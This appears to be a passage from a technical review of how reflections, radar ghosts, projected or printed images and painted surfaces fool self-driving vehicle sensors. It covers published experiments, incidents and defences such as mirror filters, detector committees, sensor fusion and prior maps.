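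To test whether the filter changes how a vehicle behaves, the team connected Autoware to CARLA and drove the same turn repeatedly. In some of the drives, a simulated car with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds followed the vehicle.

| Simulated drive | Drives with a stop | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
| Mirror board in place, reflection switched off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
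| Reflection, no MirrorGuard | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Reflection, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The drives with the reflection switched off rule out the board itself as the cause. Without the filter, the vehicle stood still for less than two seconds each time before moving off, but the following car still hit it. The vehicle slowed to about 2 metres a second in this turn even when nothing was wrong, so the collisions were probably at low speed. The drives within each row differed mainly in when the software started, so twenty stops in twenty drives are weak evidence about other junctions.

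Speed is one limit on the filter. At 35 km/h in simulation, it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom was visible for only three scans. Autoware barely detected the phantom on those drives either. Bouferroum and colleagues restrict their claims to flat, stationary mirrors and a single reflection on each leg of the path. They have not tested the filter in rain or fog, and all nine real recordings come from one sensor at one site. Three of the researchers also worked on the original mirror experiments, so an independent test would be useful.

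### Glass, wet roads and polished vehicles

The usual reflectors along most roads are glass windows, wet road surfaces and glossy vehicle bodies, rather than silvered mirrors. Yahia and colleagues name all three as behaving like mirrors, but each differs from an ideal mirror in a way that changes what the sensors record.

Ordinary window glass reflects about 8 per cent of the light that strikes it head-on. Light from a sunlit car reflects off the glass once before reaching a camera, and 8 per cent of it can be plainly visible against a dark shop interior. A lidar pulse must reflect off the glass twice, on its way to the car and on its way back, which reduces it to about 0.6 per cent (0.08² = 0.0064). The lidar will often record no copy of the car and instead get returns from the goods and walls inside the shop, which helps expose a reflection that would fool a camera. Lidar helps less when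 it is pointed along a row of shopfronts, because glass reflects far more light at a shallow angle. It can also help less with office windows, because many have coatings that keep out heat by reflecting infrared light, which lidar uses.

The opacity rule also fails for clear glass. A filter that deleted everything behind a large, flat, upright surface would delete a real person seen through the side panel of a bus shelter. MirrorGuard's darkness check might prevent this, because light dims less when it passes through clear glass twice than the reflected copies did in the mirror tests, but a person in dark clothes would still be hard to tell from a reflection.

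In two public recordings of city driving, the vehicle passed a line of storefronts and MirrorGuard removed nothing from the road ahead. This is limited evidence that the filter rarely deletes real objects in such streets. It doesn't show that the filter would remove a storefront reflection, and Bouferroum and colleagues say that glazed facades and wet roads still need a dedicated test.

A wet road acts as a horizontal mirror, so a brake light 0.8 metres above the road appears to have a copy 0.8 metres below it. Lidar software can fairly easily reject phantom returns from below the road once it has located the road surface. Missing returns may cause more trouble, because a smooth film of water deflects pulses forward and leaves gaps where the road should be. A camera does not measure depth directly, so a detector may well report the reflection as a second pair of lights.

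When a polished vehicle moves, the reflections in it move too. If a flat, shiny panel shifts half a metre towards the sensor, the copy of a stationary object shifts a full metre. A parked car reflected in the side of a bus that is pulling out could therefore appear to drive into the road at twice the bus's sideways speed. Most bodywork is also curved, which distorts or breaks up the copy. MirrorGuard does not cover moving or curved reflective surfaces.

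### Radar ghosts

Whether a surface acts as a mirror depends on how rough it is compared with the wavelength. Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, thousands of times longer than lidar's. The longer wavelength makes radar resistant to weather, as *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) explains, but it also makes many surfaces act as mirrors. A wall that scatters laser light in all directions can reflect radar in a single direction.

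Researchers call false detections caused by reflections ghosts. Radar can produce them in more ways than lidar because it illuminates a wide area at once and works out direction from the returning wave, so the signal can take different routes out and back. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) describes a case in which the signal bounces off a wall, hits the object and returns directly. The ghost appears in the same direction as the real object but farther away.

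If a wall that reflects radar replaces the mirror in the earlier example, one object can produce four detections. The direct path to the object is 5 metres, and the path via the wall is 16.3 metres.

| Outward route | Return route | Measured distance | Apparent position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 5.0 m | (4, 3), correct |
| By the wall | Direct | 10.6 m | (8.5, 6.4) |
| Direct | By the wall | 10.6 m | (10.5, 2.0) |
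| By the wall | By the wall | 16.3 m | (16, 3) |

These positions depend on the radar measuring direction accurately. *Detection of Ghost Targets for Automotive Radar in the Presence of Multipath* (2023) points out that echoes from several paths can overlap and distort the direction estimate. Echoes that have bounced more times are usually weaker and produce fewer points, so software is less likely to mistake them for objects.

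The regular geometry can help identify ghosts, since one object and one wall should account for several detections. Some methods look for this pattern in the distances and speeds, but a slow ghost in a crowded scene can blend in with stationary objects. The pattern is also harder to detect if the real object is out of sight and returns no direct echo.

The last row of the table gives the same position as the lidar's false point. A metal facade smooth enough to reflect both signals can therefore produce a lidar phantom and a radar ghost in the same place. Sensor fusion usually treats agreement between two sensors as strong evidence, but here the same facade causes both errors.

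### Finding the reflecting surface

A system can assess each doubtful object separately, as the detectors that Wu and colleagues tested do, or it can find the mirror or pane and treat whatever appears inside it as unreliable. To train a network to find these surfaces, annotators outline mirrors and glass in many photographs, and the network learns to label each pixel as mirror, glass or neither.

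Several clues in an image can reveal a mirror. It often has a frame, and the scene changes abruptly at its edge. It may also show a reversed copy of something elsewhere in the image, including any lettering. Reflections in clear glass are harder to identify because they overlap with whatever is behind the pane. One clue is that the front and back surfaces of the glass can produce two slightly shifted reflections. Reflected light also tends to be polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. A camera with polarising filters can measure this, but an ordinary colour camera can't.

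Estimated depth is of limited help in identifying reflections. Stereo cameras that match a reflection correctly place it behind the mirror, as lidar does, so the mirror looks like an opening in the wall. An open garage with a car inside looks the same. The vehicle can check for a reflection by applying the virtual-image formula in reverse. If a car detected at (16, 3) is a reflection, the real car must be at (4, 3). If the sensors also detect a car there, with a matching shape and a mirrored heading, the one behind the wall is almost certainly a reflection. If (4, 3) is out of view, this check cannot determine whether the car behind the wall is real.

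Some lidars can detect the mirror more directly. Kim and Paek (2025), in *LiDAR Reflection Recovery via Shadow Boxing*, used a sensor that records two echoes of one pulse. When the pulse hits a mirror, most of the light goes on to the reflected object and produces a strong echo, while the mirror's surface returns a weak one. These weak echoes made up only 0.4 per cent of all points, but they formed a dense patch on the mirror. Their program groups these points, fits a plane to them and marks the region behind the plane where reflected points must lie.

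The program then moves those points back to where the object really is. In an indoor test with a mirror behind a person, it recovered the side of the person facing away from the sensor. It processed 8.8 scans a second on a graphics processor, close to the sensor's 10, but only 2.7 on an ordinary processor. The evidence is slight, because the tests took place in one laboratory with three objects, and the results are reconstructed shapes without measured position errors. The method is also designed for a rectangular mirror with a frame, and the number of weak echoes varied a lot with the mirror's angle.

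Kim and Paek also point to 3DRef, a public dataset of reflections in colour images and lidar scans, which researchers could use to compare cameras and lidar more systematically.

### Why simulators leave reflections out

Standard simulators often don't reproduce the false objects that mirrors and glass create in lidar data. CARLA's lidar follows each ray to the first surface it meets and records the distance. It treats every surface as matt, so a mirror produces returns like those of a painted board, with no phantom objects behind it. Good results in such a simulator therefore don't show that a driving system can handle lidar phantoms.

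Following reflected rays takes more computing and requires data that scene designers rarely have, such as how much infrared light each window reflects at each angle. Simulated camera images can also get reflections wrong, because many graphics engines save time by building them from a stored picture of the surroundings or from what is already on the screen. A pedestrian outside the camera's view may then be missing from a shop window that should reflect him.

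Bouferroum and colleagues simulated reflections in CARLA by placing a second, virtual lidar at the mirror image of the real one. Their program keeps a return from the virtual lidar only if the line between them crosses the mirror. It then places that return along the real sensor's corresponding beam, at a distance equal to the length of the reflected path, and removes any direct returns from behind the mirror. They also applied this method to a scan of a room and compared the result with a scan that included a real mirror. The measured points around the phantom were typically 6 centimetres from the nearest simulated point.

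However, correct geometry in the simulator was not enough to train models that worked on real recordings. After training on simulated data, the five models found at least 96.6 per cent of phantom returns in new simulated drives, but on the real recordings at most 2.9 per cent of the returns they removed came from a reflection. MirrorGuard did well on both simulated and real data with the same design values, though two of the simulator's brightness settings came from measurements of real mirrors. Such a simulator seems more useful for checking a method based on physical rules than for teaching a network to recognise reflections.

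### Mirrors that reveal hidden road users

Road authorities put traffic mirrors at blind corners because the reflections are useful to drivers. A vehicle that discarded every reflected object would lose the information these mirrors provide. In *Traffic Mirror-Aware POMDP Behavior Planning for Autonomous Urban Driving*, Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues show how a planner could use it.

Locating a hidden car through a traffic mirror is difficult, partly because the mirror is small in the camera image. Any error in the mirror's assumed angle also doubles in the reflected line of sight, so a 1-degree error shifts the estimated position of a car 30 metres beyond the mirror by about a metre. Traffic mirrors are usually convex too, which widens the view but makes objects look smaller. *Assessment of Vehicular Vision Obstruction Due to Driver-Side B-Pillar* (2023) notes that this effect in cars'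 convex mirrors leads people to judge objects to be farther away.

The planner therefore needs only a rough answer. A map stores each mirror's position and the lane or crossing it shows. The perception system reports a probability, P_m, that something in the mirror is approaching. Separately, the planner estimates from the surroundings how likely a hidden road user is to emerge, P_a, and then adjusts this estimate:

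adjusted probability = P_a + tanh(5 × (P_m − 0.5)), limited to the range from 0 to 1

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is 0 when P_m is 0.5, so an undecided report changes nothing. With an initial estimate of 0.40, the formula gives these values:

| Report from the mirror, P_m | Adjustment | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.46 | 0.00 |

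In simulation, a planner without the mirror crept up to a blind junction to see round the corner. The mirror-aware planner drove through at a fairly steady speed when the junction was empty, and slowed to let another car pass when one was coming. It behaved similarly at a crossing behind a parked vehicle. Another version was rewarded for keeping the mirror in view, so it dropped back from a truck that was blocking the mirror.

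The simulator supplied the mirror reports, so these tests measured planning but not perception. This matters because a camera could easily miss a cyclist in a small, dirty mirror and produce a report like the one in the last row of the table. That report of 0.4 is only slightly below undecided, yet it reduces a 40 per cent chance of a hidden road user to zero. A more cautious rule would raise the estimated risk quickly when the detector finds a road user in the mirror, but when it finds none, would lower the risk only as far as the detector's measured miss rate justifies.

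## Separating pictures and projections from solid objects

A poster is in one way easier to check than a mirror, because lidar pulses bounce straight back from its surface and give the correct distance. The vehicle still has to determine that the person at that distance is a printed image, and its sensors may give conflicting evidence about whether anyone is there.

### A van and a bus

In 2017, researchers at Cognata, which builds simulators for testing driving software, found that image-recognition software had marked cyclists pictured on the back of a van as real. The software was working on images from an ordinary camera, according to MIT Technology Review. This was a detection error, and there is no report of a car braking for the van. Cognata's chief executive, Danny Atsmon, used the case to argue for combining different types of sensor, since lidar has trouble with glass, radar senses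 mainly metal, and pictures can fool a camera.

The origin of the London bus story is hard to trace. The earliest account that later reports cite is an article in The Telegraph. It relayed a story from John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, about a driverless vehicle that made an emergency stop because its software mistook life-size pictures of film actors on the side of a bus for people in the road. McDermid spoke at a press briefing in early 2026, on the day news broke of Waymo's plan for a pilot taxi service in London, but the notice of that briefing, Science Media Centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London*, does not mention a bus.

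The retellings differ on whose vehicle it was. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* follows The Telegraph and names no operator. Antena 3 follows the Express and places the stop on a London street, then turns to Waymo's expansion plans, which suggests a link between the two. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* attributes the stop to Waymo in its headline, but says further down that McDermid didn't name the company or say when the stop happened.

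The evidence is therefore one expert's spoken account, with no operator or date given and no recording or vehicle log to support it. It's also unclear whether he saw the stop himself. The advertisement was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a film released in 2015. Buses rarely carry film advertisements long after release, so the stop probably happened around then, before Google's self-driving project took the name Waymo in December 2016. If so, the vehicle was a prototype from about a decade ago, and the story is weak evidence about the cars now arriving in London.

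B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* gives a similar report from Sydney, where the radio host Ben Fordham told his listeners that Teslas on Autopilot were braking for his face on the backs of buses. This is an anecdote too, but the error is plausible because depictions were among the main sources of confusion in the 2018 pedestrian tests.

### How depth exposes a flat picture

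A vehicle that measures distance can use a figure's size to identify a picture. If a cyclist on a van looks like a full-size cyclist 20 metres away but the surface is only 10 metres away, the cyclist is probably a picture. This check would not have helped with the London bus, because the actors were life-size.

Two cameras side by side can measure depth from the shift of a point between their images:

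shift in pixels = focal length in pixels × distance between the cameras / distance to the point

In a stereo pair with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 centimetres apart, a point 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels between the two images. The front of a human body varies in depth by perhaps 20 centimetres, which changes the shift by only 0.15 pixels, so a body is hard to distinguish from a flat board at that distance. The space behind the person is a better clue. A wall 2 metres behind a real person shifts by 13.6 pixels, 1.4 less than the person, while a person pictured on the wall shifts by the same amount as the wall.

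Lidar measures distance to within a few centimetres, so it can detect the shape of a person's body. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, neighbouring points on a surface 30 metres away are about 5 centimetres apart, and more than 30 rows of points fall on a standing adult. Software can fit a plane to these points and measure how far each one is from it. Points on a poster should be within the measurement error, but those on a person's face, arms and feet are often 10 centimetres or more from the plane. At 100 metres, only about ten rows fall on the same adult, which makes the test less reliable.

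Radar measures speed, which can help distinguish a person from a picture of one. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the trunk, so the echo contains a spread of velocities, while a cyclist printed on a van moves at the van's speed. This doesn't help with a person who is standing still. Most older automotive radars also measure height poorly, so they can't recover a person's outline.

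A flat surface, such as the back of a van, may still be dangerous to hit. The car should detect the van with cyclists pictured on it as one solid object and follow it at a normal distance. The table shows what each sensor would probably report in good conditions.

| Scene | Camera detector | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists pictured on a van | Cyclists | One flat surface | One moving metal object |
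| Person on a bus shelter poster | Pedestrian | Flat surface beside the lane | A stationary echo from the shelter |
| Person projected onto the road | Pedestrian | Empty road | No echo from a person |
| Wall painted to look like the road ahead | Open road | Flat surface across the lane | Depends on the wall's material |

### Experiments with projected and printed images

The Mobileye 630 PRO is a camera and small display that owners can add to an existing car. It reads speed-limit signs and warns of hazards, but it can't brake or steer. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) fitted one to a car and drove at about 25 km/h on a closed road towards signs projected onto a white screen. The device accepted all of them, including signs in colours that real traffic signs don't use. It also accepted a sign projected onto the leaves of a tree.

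Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context. This slightly overstates the results, which come from a few demonstrations without a stated number of runs. The device accepted signs despite an odd colour or an absurd location, but either could still have lowered its internal confidence.

They also attached a printed lottery advertisement to the back of a car and followed it round a closed car park. The winning numbers looked like speed-limit signs, and the Mobileye display showed limits of 30 and 50 km/h. The researchers had added the 30 to the advertisement, but the 50 was in the original, which makes the 50 one of the few documented look-alikes that fooled a commercial product without tampering. A driver can ignore a wrong number on a display, but the same error might make a car that adjusts its own speed to the signs it reads slow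 down or speed up.

The same group, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, had earlier tested a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The car detected a pedestrian projected onto a closed road and braked to 14 miles an hour. In another demonstration, a screen in the road played a video advertisement in which a stop sign appeared for half a second. A Model X with a newer computer, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road.

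These demonstrations show that such errors can affect braking. They don't establish how often this happens, and Tesla has since changed both the software and the sensors.

### Why radar did not prevent the braking

The Model X had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. The car braked even though nobody was there for either to detect. The researchers' explanation is that such systems rely on the camera to avoid potentially fatal mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian. This is plausible because ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres and radar echoes from people are weak, so the absence of an echo is poor evidence that the road is clear.

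How much an absent echo should count depends on how often the sensor misses real people. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

new odds of a real person = old odds × P(no echo if a person is there) / P(no echo if only a picture is there)

Suppose the camera image alone gives a 90 per cent probability that the object is a real person, or odds of 9 to 1. The values below are made up, on the assumption that the second sensor's errors are independent of the camera's.

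| Second sensor | No echo from a real person | No echo from a projection | Chance of a real person if there is no echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 30% | 95% | 74% |
| Lidar | 1% | 98% | 8% |

If the camera detects a person and the radar does not, a real person is still more likely than a picture, so braking is reasonable. A picture is far more likely if it is the lidar that detects no person. But lidar misses more people in thick fog, or when they are far away and wearing dark clothes, so a rule that lidar always overrides the camera would be dangerous.

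Simple voting has a similar problem. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will rarely miss one, but it will brake for the false positives of both. If it waits until both agree, it avoids most false positives but misses any person whom one sensor fails to detect. A network that takes the raw data from both sensors can learn a more flexible rule. But it needs training examples in which the sensors conflict to learn when to distrust the camera, and recorded driving contains few such examples.

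A 2016 crash in Florida shows what can happen when software discounts a real radar echo. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck trailer crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white trailer against a bright sky. The car had radar, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later said the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead road signs, to avoid false braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to identify a truck crossing the car's path.

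### A committee of small models

The Ben-Gurion group also developed GhostBusters, a check that uses only camera images and examines an object after the ordinary detector has found it. The group compared hundreds of projections with real objects and listed seven properties that might separate them: size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters uses the last four, with a small neural network for each.

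The context network receives the area around a traffic sign with the sign blanked out, and predicts whether a sign belongs there. Another network examines the sign's surface in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The light network checks for unusual brightness. The depth network uses optical flow, which measures the movement of each part of the scene between video frames. As the car advances, nearby objects shift across the image faster than distant ones, while everything on a flat wall shifts together in a regular pattern.

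A fifth network, the combiner, makes the final decision. It receives the numbers from an inner layer of each of the four small networks rather than their yes-or-no answers, so it can use more detail about what each one found. For a stop sign projected onto a brick wall, the wall may be an implausible place for a sign, mortar lines may cross the lettering, and the sign may be too bright. On smooth plaster, the surface would look normal, but the location and brightness could still indicate a projection.

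The group recorded real signs on city streets at night and drove past signs projected onto nine surfaces. The group trained the system on 20,432 of these images and tested it on 5,108. It used another 20,658 images to teach the context network where signs normally stand.

When set to reject no real signs, GhostBusters caught 99.4 per cent of the projections, compared with 97.6 per cent for a single network trained on the same task. Seven existing sign detectors accepted between 81.2 and 99.7 per cent of the projections without GhostBusters, and less than 1 per cent on average with it. On 90 per cent of the images, at least one of GhostBusters' small networks disagreed with the others, which suggests that they had learned different things. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics processor.

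The check rejected no real signs in the test, but the group had adjusted the decision threshold to produce that result, so it could reject some on new streets. If it wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent of real signs, a fleet would discard 1,000 of every million it passed, while it might meet only a few projections. Rejecting a real stop sign could also cause a worse accident than accepting a projected one. Temporary signs at roadworks seem particularly likely to be rejected, because the context network has been trained on few examples of signs in such places.

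The way the data was split may also have inflated the results. Consecutive frames from a drive look much alike, so if some were used for training and others for testing, the networks were tested on images nearly identical to their training images. A stricter test would keep whole streets and surfaces out of the training data and use them only for testing.

It's also uncertain how well the method would work on ordinary posters, which were not in the test. A printed poster in daylight is no brighter than its surroundings and usually has a smooth surface, so two of the four clues become weak. Depth adds little for traffic signs, because real ones are also flat, but it should help more with pictures of people. Context would help less with people, because a real pedestrian can stand almost anywhere, including next to a bus. A version for pedestrians would need new training data, and its error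 rates might be very different.

The group also tested the system against eight kinds of deliberate image manipulation. The committee's accuracy held up better than any single member's, by more than 50 per cent on average. This supports judging several properties separately, although all eight manipulations are digital and don't represent the variety of a real street.

### Drawings on the road

Some street artists paint pictures on the ground that look stretched from most positions but solid from one. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) tested whether such drawings make detectors report a car on an empty road. They ran four detectors in CARLA, the simulator used in the mirror experiments, at speeds from 20 to 50 miles an hour.

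The detectors generally began to report a car when the vehicle was less than 10 metres from the drawing. Shuvo and Hossain averaged the share of frames with a confident false detection over distances from 3 to 9 metres, giving a score from 0 to 1. Faster R-CNN scored 0.71, SSD 0.54, YOLOv5 0.52 and RetinaNet 0.27. RetinaNet was also the worst at detecting real objects, so its low score may not mean that it is harder to fool. The score was 0.71 in sunshine, 0.63 at night and 0.56 in rain.

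At 40 miles an hour, a car covers 8 metres in less than half a second. It could not stop in time even for a real object, so hard braking would mainly endanger the vehicle behind.

The short distance is also evidence of an illusion, because a parked car on an open road would be visible long before it was 8 metres ahead. Lidar would provide a more direct check, because returns from the drawing lie on the road surface. Shuvo and Hossain tested only camera detectors, without a real road or vehicle. They also selected drawings for their ability to fool a detector, so ordinary street art would probably cause fewer errors.

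They also simulated vehicles that warn one another by radio. Deceived cars sent false emergency messages, and the extra radio traffic raised the peak age of information, the longest wait between updates about other vehicles, by 68 to 89 per cent. A single phantom could therefore affect cars that never passed the drawing.

### The painted wall

A wall painted to look like open road causes the opposite error, because the picture hides a solid obstacle. In March 2025, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes popular science videos, published a test with such a wall. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the foam wall, while a car with Luminar lidar stopped in front of it. The Tesla also hit a child-sized dummy in artificial fog and in heavy artificial rain, although it had stopped for the dummy in clear conditions.

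Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced system. They also noticed in the footage that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact, and questioned Luminar's part in the test, since the company sells lidar.

The choice of software is the most serious of these objections, because a result for Autopilot is weak evidence about a different program. The late switch-off matters less, since a system that disengages a fraction of a second before a collision has already failed to brake in time. Luminar's interest is a reason to repeat the test independently, but it does not explain why the Tesla failed to stop.

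Another video maker, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with FSD soon afterwards. A Model Y with an older computer did not react to the wall, so he had to brake. A Cybertruck with a newer computer and software detected the wall and stopped. This suggests that cameras can provide enough information to avoid such a wall, at least in good light. But the two vehicles differed in their cameras, computers and software, so the videos can't show which difference helped. There were also too few runs to estimate an error rate.

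The painted-wall test is informative about plain surfaces that resemble their background, even though drivers are unlikely to meet a painted wall. One example is the white trailer in Florida, where a camera has to detect a low-contrast obstacle.

### The dispute over camera-only cars

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021, and began removing ultrasonic sensors in late 2022. In August 2025, Musk argued on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe because, when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which sensor to trust. He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, and that the same ambiguity prevented Waymo's cars from driving on highways.

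Waymo began carrying public passengers on freeways in November 2025, which weakens his example. The company argues for using lidar and radar as well as cameras.

Musk is right that conflicts between sensors are difficult, as the projected pedestrian showed. But removing the second sensor also removes evidence that the camera might be wrong. In the made-up example above, a car with only a camera would still assign a 90 per cent probability to the projection being a person, whereas adding a good lidar would reduce that to 8 per cent. A camera-only car can partly compensate by comparing views as it moves, and it avoids false positives that radar or lidar would add. Whether it is safer overall depends on error rates, and neither company has published figures that can be fairly compared.

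The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has investigated both kinds of camera error. In February 2022 it opened an inquiry into unexpected braking in about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints. In October 2024 it opened another, covering about 2.4 million Teslas with FSD, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Neither opening notice establishes that lidar or radar would have prevented the events, but an additional sensor should help most in poor visibility.

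Vehicles with several sensors, including lidar, have also failed to avoid solid obstacles. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB found that its radar and lidar had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 1,200 vehicles after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

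A rule requiring particular sensors would be easy to check, but it would not guarantee that the software uses them well, and the Uber car would have met it. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking instead sets performance tests and leaves the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. Cars must brake for pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness, and must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when passing between two parked cars. None of these tests includes a picture. Adding a life-size poster beside the lane and a painted board across it would test for both errors without favouring either design.

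## Using motion, maps and scene context

A vehicle can often identify an ambiguous object without another sensor by comparing images taken from different places, consulting a prior map (a stored survey of the road and its fixtures), or considering what the object is attached to. Two reports from the summer of 2021 are useful for comparing these kinds of evidence. In both, a Tesla displayed traffic lights where none stood.

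### The moon and the truck

In July 2021, Jordan Nelson posted a video of his Tesla driving under a low, unusually yellow moon. The car's screen showed a yellow traffic light that seemed to come closer and pass, followed by another, according to Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021). Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* quotes Nelson as writing that the car "wanted to keep slowing down". Asked whether he could feel the slowing, he said it was noticeable but not firm, as SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* reports. A Business Insider article in the AI Incident Database mentions a second owner with a similar video, and others whose cars mistook the sun for a red light.

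The case of the truck carrying traffic lights came a few weeks earlier. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* describes the screen of a Model 3 travelling at about 80 miles an hour. The screen showed a stream of lights that seemed to fly out of the truck and pass over the car, though the truck carried only three. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* adds that the lights were switched off and that the car never seemed to brake hard for them. The car therefore probably didn't classify them as red signals, but it wrongly displayed cargo as lights fixed above the road.

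Both accounts come from drivers' videos that mainly show a display, so any explanation of what the software did is partly a guess. The evidence that would have corrected its mistake is easier to work out.

### What would have settled each case

A traffic light climbs in the camera's view as the car approaches. On a level road, its angle above the horizon is

angle = arctan(height above the camera / distance)

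A light 4 metres above the camera appears 2.3 degrees above the horizontal at 100 metres, 4.6 degrees at 50 metres and 9.1 degrees at 25 metres. A car travelling at 30 metres a second gets from 100 metres away to 25 metres away in two and a half seconds, and the moon's angle hardly changes in that time.

The moon is about half a degree wide, the same as a 30-centimetre traffic signal lens 34 metres away. Software that mistook the moon for such a lens should have predicted that the car would pass it in just over a second. The display suggests that the software treated the first light as passed and then began tracking a new one. A tracker could instead have treated the failed prediction as evidence that the object was not a traffic light.

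Motion also helps distinguish the traffic lights carried on the truck from real signals. At 80 miles an hour, or 36 metres a second, a car reaches a fixed signal 40 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds, but lights on a truck travelling at the same speed stay 40 metres ahead. Motion no longer helps if the car and the truck stop at a junction, because the lights on the truck are then stationary too.

Mitchell (2021) argues in *How AI is still too young for self-driving vehicles* that stereo vision would have shown that the moon was too far away to be a traffic light. Calculations for the stereo pair in the earlier example support this. A light 34 metres away shifts by about 9 pixels between the images, while the moon doesn't measurably shift. Mitchell also infers that the Tesla didn't use stereo, but the video isn't enough to establish that. A single distance measurement would not have helped with the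 truck, because its lights were solid objects.

A map showing no signals on that stretch of road would have been evidence against both errors. A map is less useful near a signalled junction, where the moon can appear just behind a mapped traffic light.

| Evidence | Moon | Lights on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent motion | Settles it if the car is moving | Settles it if the truck is moving |
| Distance at one moment | Settles it | Doesn't help |
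| Prior map | Helps away from mapped signals | Helps away from mapped signals |
| General knowledge | The moon's position is predictable | Trucks carry equipment |

General knowledge is the hardest of these to program. Jalopnik suggests that engineers could write a special rule for this truck, but the rule would fail on a truck that looked different.

### Where a traffic light can be

Self-driving cars have used maps to find traffic lights since Google's early work. In *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, Fairfield and Urmson (2011) note that a car can perceive the state of a standard traffic light only by sight. They developed a way to map the three-dimensional positions of lights automatically, and their car used the map to predict where each light would appear. The map also recorded what each light controlled, so a car going straight could disregard the signal for the left-turn lane.

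To find a mapped light, the vehicle estimates its own position and heading, then projects the light's stored position into the camera image. Suppose a light is 50 metres ahead and 4 metres above a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It should appear 1,000 × 4 / 50 = 80 pixels above the horizon. A sideways position error of half a metre moves the expected point by 10 pixels, and a heading error of half a degree moves it by another 9. A search box 60 pixels square allows for both errors and for the size of the housing. The box covers less than 0.2 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image, so the software can disregard a red logo almost anywhere in the image.

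Using a map to predict where traffic lights will appear in an image requires accurate maps and positioning. According to *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation* (Barnes, Maddern and Posner, 2015), developers had to either achieve that accuracy or search the whole image and accept more false detections. The paper combines the two approaches in a probabilistic method that uses the scene's layout to estimate where traffic lights are more likely to be.

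A tram that Siemens demonstrated in Potsdam in 2018 used a map and rules about signals to check what its cameras detected. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team mapped the signals on a six-kilometre route by hand, including each one's height and type. The software used the map to choose which part of the image to pass to the detector, and enlarged that part so that distant signals were big enough to recognise. It discarded detections whose size did not fit the mapped signal, or whose state that signal could not show. It then combined the remaining detections over time and across cameras, using rules about which lamps can be lit together and which state can follow which.

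The tram planned to stop at every mapped signal until it identified permission to go. Palmer and colleagues report that it never passed a signal where it should have stopped, although its detector found, on average, fewer than half of the labelled signal lamps in sunny test images with reflections. A safety driver was always on board. The stopping rule protects against missed lamps only at mapped signals.

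Waymo now describes its detailed maps, which it updates continuously, as one more input alongside the sensors. It says the maps help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and leave the onboard computer more capacity to process what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Its 2025 account of its AI says the driving model also produces map data from what the sensors detect, which the car could in principle compare with the stored map.

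### The clock tower with a map

In the earlier clock tower example, the classifier gave "tram" 0.54 and "building" 0.37. Leaving the bus aside, the odds are 1.49 to 1 in favour of a tram. Suppose the map shows no rails on this street, which makes trams 50 times less likely there, relative to buildings, than in the training data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds of a tram = 1.49 × 1/50 = 0.030

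probability of a tram = 0.030 / 1.030 = 2.9 per cent

The vehicle now has good reason to treat the object as a building, although the image has not changed. The factor of 50 has to compare how common trams are on the street with how common they were in the training data, because the classifier's scores already reflect the training data. Multiplying by the frequency on the street alone would count the rarity of trams twice.

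Suppose the city has opened a tram line that the map doesn't include. A real tram comes round the corner in plain view, and the classifier gives odds of 20 to 1, or 95 per cent, that it is a tram. The same calculation reduces them to 0.4 to 1, or 29 per cent. The vehicle's software therefore classes the tram as probably a building and predicts that it will stay where it is. The classifier's odds would have to be more than 50 to 1 to bring the probability above one half.

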